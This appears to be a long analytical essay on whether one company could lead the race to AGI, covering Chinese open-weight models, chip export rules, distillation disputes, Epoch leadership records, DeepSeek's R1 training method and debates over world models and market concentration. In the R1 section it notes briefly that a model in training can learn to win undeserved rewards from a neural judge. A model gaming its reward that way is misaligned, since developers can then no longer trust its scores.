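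Epoch's estimates show how much followers achieve with the training compute they have. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored less than 2 ECI points below it, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Like OPT-175B, it benefited from being trained later, when better methods were available.

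The followers developed some of those better methods themselves. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so each can build on the others' work. In *Two Loops*, a paper on the website of the US government's commission on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) argues that this openness helps Chinese companies innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute. By March 2026, outsiders had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. China also has plenty of AI researchers. Judging by papers at the main academic conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although many researchers of Chinese origin work for American companies.

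Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the best recent example of an open-weight model getting close to the leaders. The blogger scaling01 thought its benchmark results made the US lead less clear. The same week, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. Heavy use doesn't show that a model is as capable as the leader's, because, as Axios pointed out, most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and these were cheap. A leader's customers can therefore go elsewhere for ordinary work, which limits what it can charge them. But these alternatives don't match the leader's best model for work that does need it, such as AI research.

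### Chips the followers rent

Moonshot rents computing power to train its models, mostly abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required overseas data centres to get a licence before they provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The threshold is the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, with reporting by Reuters.

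That threshold is tight. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need over seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Kimi K2.5 took. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a competent team might achieve 40% of that. A newer flagship would probably need more operations. A company could still do plenty of smaller work under the threshold.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, an unnamed person familiar with its operations told Reuters. A developer's lag grows by a day every day between releases, so its average lag exceeds its release-day lag by half the interval. Going from six months to 12 would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Other open developers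 might release models between Moonshot's, which would reduce the effect on the open frontier as a whole.

Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He said 2027 would be critical for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with the US to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

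### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the simplest version, the developer collects the teacher's answers to a large set of questions and trains the student to predict them token by token. Pretraining uses the same procedure, but on text people wrote on the Internet instead of worked solutions.

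Learning from a teacher model's solutions takes much less computing than reinforcement learning. A model learning by trial and error has to find a good solution before training can reinforce it. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. A teacher that can already solve the problem supplies a solution in one query. The saving in computing grows as leaders do more reinforcement learning, and Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing for related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

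A teacher model's reasoning is more useful for training a student model than its answers are. Current models write out their thinking before they respond, and these transcripts give the student the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that Anthropic considers them the most valuable data a distiller can get. Developers can also use a teacher to grade the student's work, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

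DeepSeek used 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model to train a small one, whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because the examples came from DeepSeek's own model, the result shows how well the technique can work but not how much Chinese developers have gained from American companies' models. The result also covers only a small model learning one kind of skill. Bringing a large model up to the frontier on everything takes far more data.

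Distillation teaches the student only the skills that the questions happened to exercise, and the student needs to start from a capable pretrained model, which takes chips to train. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, or the tools, training environments and experience that the leader used to make the teacher. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have suggested that if AI systems come to build their own successors, the process may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. This could be the most important limit, because a company could copy each finished model quite well and still be unable to produce the next one.

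In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because it could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to pull ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it makes its money elsewhere. His admission is useful evidence that distillation helps, since founders don't often volunteer that their products are getting worse relative to competitors'.

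### Accusations and replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models in breach of its terms. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, of which more than 13 million were MiniMax's, 3.4 million Moonshot's and 150,000 DeepSeek's. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. TechInformed reported that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee earlier that month.

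The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. In February it used its findings to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show that the controls are failing, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That may be true, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's records. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained from them, since DeepSeek's 150,000 could have been more useful than a much larger number of routine ones.

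Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic itself describes it as widely used and legitimate when a developer applies it to its own models.

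Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*, published in The Straits Times in November. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

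Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly to put small, cheap models into factories, but don't tell companies to distil American models. The review shows that distillation has spread from universities into industry, but it can't show how much of a flagship model's ability comes from it. A US official told Reuters that Washington thinks industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

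### What happened when the leaders pushed back

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some requests that it blocks. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the claim rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company admits it doesn't know how long the defences will work.

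A reduction of this size might leave followers with something useful. Anthropic's claim is about reasoning, so the reduction may not apply equally to all 180 million messages. If it did, between 1.8 million and 18 million would remain. The higher number is more than the total Anthropic complained about in February. The lower number is more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the small model, although the messages would be spread over five companies.

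Reports from the companies suggest that the safeguards are having some effect. One unnamed source told Reuters that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation. Another said that the defences had slowed Moonshot too. Chan expects the defences to affect updates to existing models first, because distillation is used in the later stages of training, while the limits on renting chips mainly threaten the big pretraining runs behind new flagships. The two measures arrived within weeks of each other, so it will be hard to tell which caused a given delay.

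Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks that Chinese developers' lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, to nearly six to 12 months. The Hindustan Times report of his estimate doesn't explain how he arrived at it, and it should carry about as much weight as Cottier's six months for GPT-3. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if distillation accounts for much, but far from all, of these developers' ability to keep up. Without it they would be slower, but they would still have their researchers, their own reinforcement learning and the open-weight models they have already published.

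### Close behind but not independent

A follower that learns from the leader's outputs can stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead or continue alone. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. The comparison is unfair to developers who do a lot of their own research, but it points to a weakness in the evidence on lags. Epoch measured its four-month lag under two conditions that American companies can change: they were selling access to most of their best models, and they hadn't yet found good ways to stop distillation.

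Blocking distillation would cost AI companies revenue. Anthropic's new safeguards might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, and a company that wanted to be certain of preventing distillation would have to stop selling its best model altogether. That would be absurd for an ordinary software business. It would be less absurd for a company whose model was more valuable doing AI research in-house than answering customers' questions, and such a company would cut off its distillers without intending to.

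For now, no single company can stop followers from distilling frontier models. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to use for training, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to one of Reuters' sources. Followers can switch like this because several American companies are close to the frontier. If one company were well ahead of all the others and blocked distillation of its models, distilling the others' models would bring a follower only as far as the second-best company had got.

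## Whether AGI through language models needs OpenAI's path

A developer that keeps up by learning from the leader's models can't show whether anyone would reach AGI without that leader. A rival could get there independently with OpenAI's recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, with a different recipe that still has a language model at its core, or with something that isn't a language model at all. Rivals have already matched OpenAI using much the same recipe, but it is harder to say whether they would have found the later improvements on their own. So far, nobody has shown a system without a language model that does anything like the same range of work.

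### A recipe with several parents

OpenAI didn't invent most of its recipe. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the kind of neural network inside nearly all LLMs, and published it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. At each layer, a transformer calculates how much weight each token should give to other tokens in the text, and mixes in their information in those proportions. During training it does this for a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel and made networks as large as GPT-3 practical to train. The method of steering a network with human ratings also came partly from outside OpenAI, in a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers.

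Anthropic is even closer to OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and the researchers listed first on OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

Given this ancestry, it isn't surprising that Google and Anthropic can do what OpenAI does, and they are poor evidence for a separate route to AGI. If the method all three companies share has a limit, they will probably all reach it.

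### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times. This makes the contest sound more open than it was, because a new leading model can replace one from the same company.

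Of the 17 record-setting models after GPT-4 in the scores that Epoch AI gives, OpenAI made 12, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Only nine of the 17 changes were from one company to another. The release dates give these spells by company:

| Company with the top score | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 |
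| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 |

OpenAI led about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google DeepMind 5%. OpenAI's four spells in the lead averaged more than five months, compared with seven weeks for a typical model.

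The last change of leader, on 9 June 2026, is doubtful. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, but another edition of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change, and some increases are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A stricter rule would lengthen several leads.

However, OpenAI's leads were small or short-lived. Its largest lead since GPT-4 came in December 2024, when o1 scored 7.5 points more than the best model from any other company. Google passed o1 after 98 days. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six points ahead of Anthropic's best released model, and Anthropic had caught up by June. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, gaining six points would take five months, but Anthropic did it in less than half that time.

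The list of contenders isn't fixed at three companies either. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of OpenAI's best score. A year later Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, compared with 154.6 for the best Google model then in the table, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google recovered in the autumn. On the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

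The ranking of these three also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon did best on a test of business workflows, scoring 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for vetted users, did best on a test of scientific research, with 74.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* soon claimed the top score on that test, nine points above the previous Astra's 68.1%. It also put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Companies choose which results to advertise, so these comparisons don't establish who is ahead overall, but they make it hard to argue that any of the three has something the others can't build.

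If LLMs can reach AGI, OpenAI is very unlikely to be the only company that could get them there. If it had shut down at the start of 2026, the best remaining models would have been at most a few months behind. But the record is also compatible with an oligopoly, since only three companies have ever held the top score. It also doesn't show that the rivals would have advanced as fast without OpenAI to follow. The best evidence on that is how they learned to make models reason.

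### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 model in December. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose both when OpenAI trained the model for longer and when the model spent longer on each answer, so developers could use extra compute to improve results after training as well as during it.

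OpenAI kept the training algorithm, the data and the scoring method secret. It published several full chains of thought as examples but showed customers only summaries, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what its output looked like and that more computing power improved it, but they had to work out how to train such a model themselves.

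### What R1-Zero and k1.5 did

A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5, each with a paper explaining its method.

DeepSeek's paper also describes an experiment called R1-Zero. The researchers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and went straight to reinforcement learning without giving it examples of good reasoning. They gave it problems with answers that a program could check and told it to write out its thinking before its answer. It earned rewards for correct mathematics answers and for computer programs that passed a set of tests. There was also a minor requirement to format the response correctly. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as a judge, because a model in training can learn to get undeserved rewards from one.

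For each problem the model made a group of attempts, and training compared them with one another. If attempt *i* received reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training reinforces the right attempts and discourages the wrong ones in proportion to these numbers. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

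R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and go back when an approach failed, without being shown how. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand worked solutions, then alternated between reinforcement learning and ordinary training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

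Moonshot started from worked examples, and its model, k1.5, handled images as well as text, but its core method was similar. k1.5 scored 77.5% on the same competition. Moonshot didn't use a search through many possible lines of reasoning or a second model that graded each step, though many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other. DeepSeek reported trying both without much success. Both companies got most of the way to o1's performance by rewarding correct final answers on a large scale.

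R1 scored 139.7 on the broader ECI, 3 points below the full o1 (142.7) but above o1-preview (135.8), which OpenAI had released four months earlier. For the next five weeks, R1 was the highest-scoring model from any company other than OpenAI, including Google and Anthropic.

### Discovery or imitation

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it didn't publish the evidence. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used for pretraining contained some answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

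R1-Zero is unlikely to have learned to reason by directly copying o1. Its reinforcement learning used no worked solutions from anyone, and OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning from customers. Other groups soon got similar behaviour on a small scale. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had used the approach to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to solve number puzzles, for under $30 of computing.

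The denial matters less if reinforcement learning mainly brings out what pretraining has already put in, as Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025. Given hundreds of attempts per question, the pretrained models they tested solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning, which were better mainly at getting the answer on the first try. If that holds for R1, anything its base model learned from OpenAI's outputs could have helped a good deal, but nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much it learned from them.

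The one-company argument depends more on whether DeepSeek and Moonshot would have done this if o1 had never appeared. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison method in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on training a small model to do mathematics. The company previewed R1 in November, ten weeks after o1-preview, which would have been a very short time to start from nothing. Chains of thought were also familiar, since Google researchers had described in 2022 how asking a model for intermediate steps improved its answers.

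So DeepSeek already had most of the parts, and had probably started some of the work. o1 proved that scaling this up was worth the money, as GPT-3 had in 2020. In Cottier's terms, this was closer to incremental research than to multiple discovery, with a strong push from OpenAI's publicity. Without o1, somebody else would probably have reached the same result within about a year, though this is a guess, like Cottier's six months for GPT-3, and has less work behind it.

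The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals can reproduce a major improvement from very little information, but weaker evidence that they would make such improvements without a leader to show them what to try.

### How much the change of recipe weakened the leaders

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from R1. Grogan argues that large-scale pretraining gives no lasting competitive advantage, because open models can reach the frontier cheaply with better training after pretraining, more computing time for each answer, and software that combines models with search and other tools. His main example is DeepSeek, which he says matched or beat o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million.

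Both parts of that claim need qualifying. R1 scored lower than o1 on the ECI, and the 90% uncertainty ranges don't easily explain the gap. The $6 million was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. It excluded earlier experiments and the later reinforcement learning.

Grogan's stronger point is that GPT-5 was a better model than the earlier GPT-4.5 despite using less pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 also scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A company that had not adopted this training would have fallen behind quickly, however much it spent on pretraining.

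But compute still matters. Reinforcement learning requires enormous numbers of attempts, and a model that thinks for longer uses more compute each time it runs. A follower with few chips now needs enough for those jobs too. R1 showed that the new method gave newcomers an opening, but the leading companies then adopted it with more hardware.

### Building AGI without a language model

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks all of these companies are taking the wrong approach because LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to pursue an alternative.

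One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token and can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The weak point is the assumption that the model can't recover. R1-Zero learned to notice mistakes and go back, and the formula doesn't apply to a model that can do that.

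LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. The text used to train the largest LLMs contains about as much data, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. By watching, a child learns how objects move and what happens when people push them, which text describes only in part. One can object that most visual data is repetitive and that blind children also grow up intelligent. Still, people learn practical skills from far fewer examples than LLMs appear to need.

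LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment and what would happen if the system took a given action. He wants the network to turn each scene of a video into a more abstract description and predict the next description rather than every pixel, since much of the detail, such as the movement of leaves, is impossible to predict and doesn't matter. To plan, the system tries out possible actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

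Meta tested this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which it trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Using real robot arms in places it had not seen in training, the system picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere with a success rate of 65% to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the skill is very narrow compared with what people mean by AGI.

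David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has a different objection. He thinks AI trained on human text will be limited by what humans already know, so AI should learn mainly from its own experience. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, also raised about $1 billion in 2026. The best support for his view is AlphaZero, which he and his colleagues built at DeepMind. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the strongest existing programs. But most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game. One of the best results for learning from experience outside games, DeepMind's AlphaProof, still used a pretrained language model. It combined the model with AlphaZero's method and helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

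Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, has shown the least. Investors valued his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that current models generalise far worse than people, and that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He didn't describe his own approach, which may include a language model. His company is evidence that serious people who can raise money doubt the current approach, but not that they have a better one.

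### What the models of 2026 can do

Results from 2026 have weakened the case that LLMs can't cope with unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting, and they score higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all the games. At launch, the best LLM scored 0.5%.

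By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was claiming a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and quoted a remark that Astra had beaten the human efficiency baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the 99.9% came from a setup using OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the same for every developer.

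The lower figure is the right one for comparing companies. The higher figure also counts when judging whether LLMs are a dead end, because any system people would use includes memory and other software around the model. By either figure, systems built around a language model can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which they could almost never do six months earlier.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, with good reason. The games are short and their worlds are small, and developers had months to train on games of the same general type. Success in a game also doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model worked out is lost unless the surrounding software saves it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an LLM could learn a new job over several months, as a person does.

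LLMs have also made progress with robots, where LeCun's argument should be strongest. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. According to Hindustan Times, it did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model also improved on robot tasks for which it had no explicit training, and that real robots under its control unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real robots hard to control. But a system that had learned nothing useful about the physical world shouldn't be able to do these tasks.

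Longer tasks provide some evidence against the argument that errors accumulate until a model fails. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. For eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working as assistants, which wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The resulting system started up on a laptop. This would have been nearly impossible if every early mistake had been fatal. However, it is a single demonstration that Anthropic chose to publicise, and software is unusually easy to test while it is being built.

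Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it excels at some work but is weak at other work that people would find no harder. More ordinary tests also show this unevenness. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks on an ordinary computer, and took about 40 minutes per task.

None of this refutes LeCun's claim about where LLMs will end up, but his side has had to abandon several earlier predictions of where they would stall, and no rival approach has produced anything as general. The dispute is also becoming partly about definitions. Today's systems add images, reinforcement learning, tools and stored notes to a network that began by predicting text. If such a system also acquired a proper world model and then reached AGI, LeCun could fairly say that the text predictor hadn't been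 enough, and OpenAI that its path had worked.

### If LeCun is right

If AGI required a different kind of system, the leading LLM companies would lose part of their advantage, even if they had led for years. Their models' weights, their collections of training problems and their experience of what makes an LLM improve would all be worth less.

Chips and money would keep most of their value. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and runs on the same kind of hardware as an LLM. Learning from video, or from long experience in simulated worlds, could take more computing than learning from text. The $1 billion that LeCun and Silver have each raised is a small part of what a leading LLM company spends. If either of them published a method that clearly worked, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could redirect their data centres towards it, much as DeepMind turned to LLMs after GPT-3. Google would have some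 advantages, because it has YouTube's videos and a world-model project, Genie. The concern might then be Google's control over AGI instead of OpenAI's.

A small company would have a better chance of staying ahead if it kept the method to itself. SSI has said its first product will be a safe superintelligence, so it wouldn't have to reveal what works by selling earlier versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and o1. But it would still need a lot of computing power. In 2025 it was getting much of its computing power from Google, whose parent company had also invested in SSI.

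## What could let one company pull away from the rest

The leading companies have stayed within months of one another since 2024, and a lead of that size wouldn't keep the others from reaching AGI. But the lead could grow if being ahead made further progress easier. A company with more customers can spread its training costs across more of them and learn from more people's use of its models. A company with better models can use them to do research faster, and it can keep them to itself. The commercial advantages haven't yet produced a dominant company. Faster research is the more serious possibility, and the hardest for outsiders to measure.

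### Expensive to train, cheap to sell

Training costs the same whether a model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. If training costs *F*, serving one user for a year costs *v*, and there are *n* users, then

average cost per user = *F*/*n* + *v*

Suppose training a model costs $5 billion and serving each user costs $20. The average cost per user is then $30 for a company with 500 million users and $120 for one with 50 million. At a price of $40, the larger company would make a profit and the smaller one would lose $80 per user.

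In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider whether costs like these will leave the market with one seller or a handful. This happened in many digital platform markets in the 2000s. Several companies competed for years at a loss, most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. AI models have the same large economies of scale, and one general model can serve programmers, travellers and hospitals. Users' reluctance to switch also protects whoever is ahead. But network effects are weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

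Fixed costs also grow faster for AI developers than for the platforms. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If sales grow more slowly than that, they can pay for fewer and fewer developers. Suppose sales provide $90 billion a year for training, enough for nine developers to spend $10 billion each. If training costs triple every year and the money only doubles, it can pay for six developers after one year, four after two and fewer than three after three. If the money also triples, it can still pay for nine. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or sales will grow faster. They think rising costs help explain several deals in 2024, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI.

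Their own paper shows how hard tipping is to predict. The first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Competition had pushed prices down until they barely covered the cost of running the models. That is good for customers, but the competition may not last, since the platforms also went through a period of heavy losses before most of them disappeared.

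### Which layers are concentrated

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. US antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

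Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this index to every layer of the AI supply chain:

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography (printing circuits on chips) | 10,000 | 1 |

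On these figures, the market for models hasn't tipped and may even have become much less concentrated. Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's products built on them, at 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. That share alone would add 4,761 points to the index. Spending isn't the same as use, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

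However, the score for model use is a weaker guide to AGI than it seems. Akimitsu accepts that concentration isn't the same as market power, and that an index can mislead if it groups products that buyers can't substitute for one another. Such grouping isn't much of a problem for chip packaging, where customers have almost no alternative, but it is a bigger one for models, because a company that sorts emails can use any of a dozen and a company that does AI research wants the best one. Only three developers have ever held the top score on Epoch's index. If they split demand for the best models equally, the HHI for that market would be 3,333.

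A developer could also pull away by securing inputs further up the supply chain that its rivals need. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is a small part of it. The damage comes from losing the input altogether. A developer that secured most of the world's advanced packaging could therefore hold its rivals back without having a better model, which is roughly Altman's scenario of one company depriving the rest of chips. But the supplier would have to agree, and a supplier with several rich customers has good reasons not to become dependent on one.

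The company with the leading model isn't necessarily the one that benefits from a computing bottleneck. Google is better protected than most because it designs its own AI chips. OpenAI was in a weaker position when Korinek and Vipra wrote, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. They thought Microsoft could use its cloud contract to "strangle" OpenAI.

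### Learning from users

When users rephrase questions, reject answers or correct code, they show what a model gets wrong, and the developer can train on this data if its terms allow. A better model attracts more users, whose data helps make the next model better. This process is often called a data flywheel, and *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows when it would lead to monopoly.

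Their condition is that companies learn from new data faster than old data loses its value. A much simpler model than theirs gives the idea. Let *x* be the leader's advantage over its rival in useful data. Each month the advantage attracts extra users, whose data adds *βx*, while ageing removes *δx*. The monthly change is then

Δ*x* = (*β* − *δ*)*x*

If *β* is 8% and *δ* is 5%, the advantage grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. If *β* is 3%, it shrinks by 2% a month and halves in just under three years. In the first case, equal companies can't stay equal, because any small accidental lead keeps growing. Zhang and Zhang get this result without assuming that any company sells below cost or keeps new companies out.

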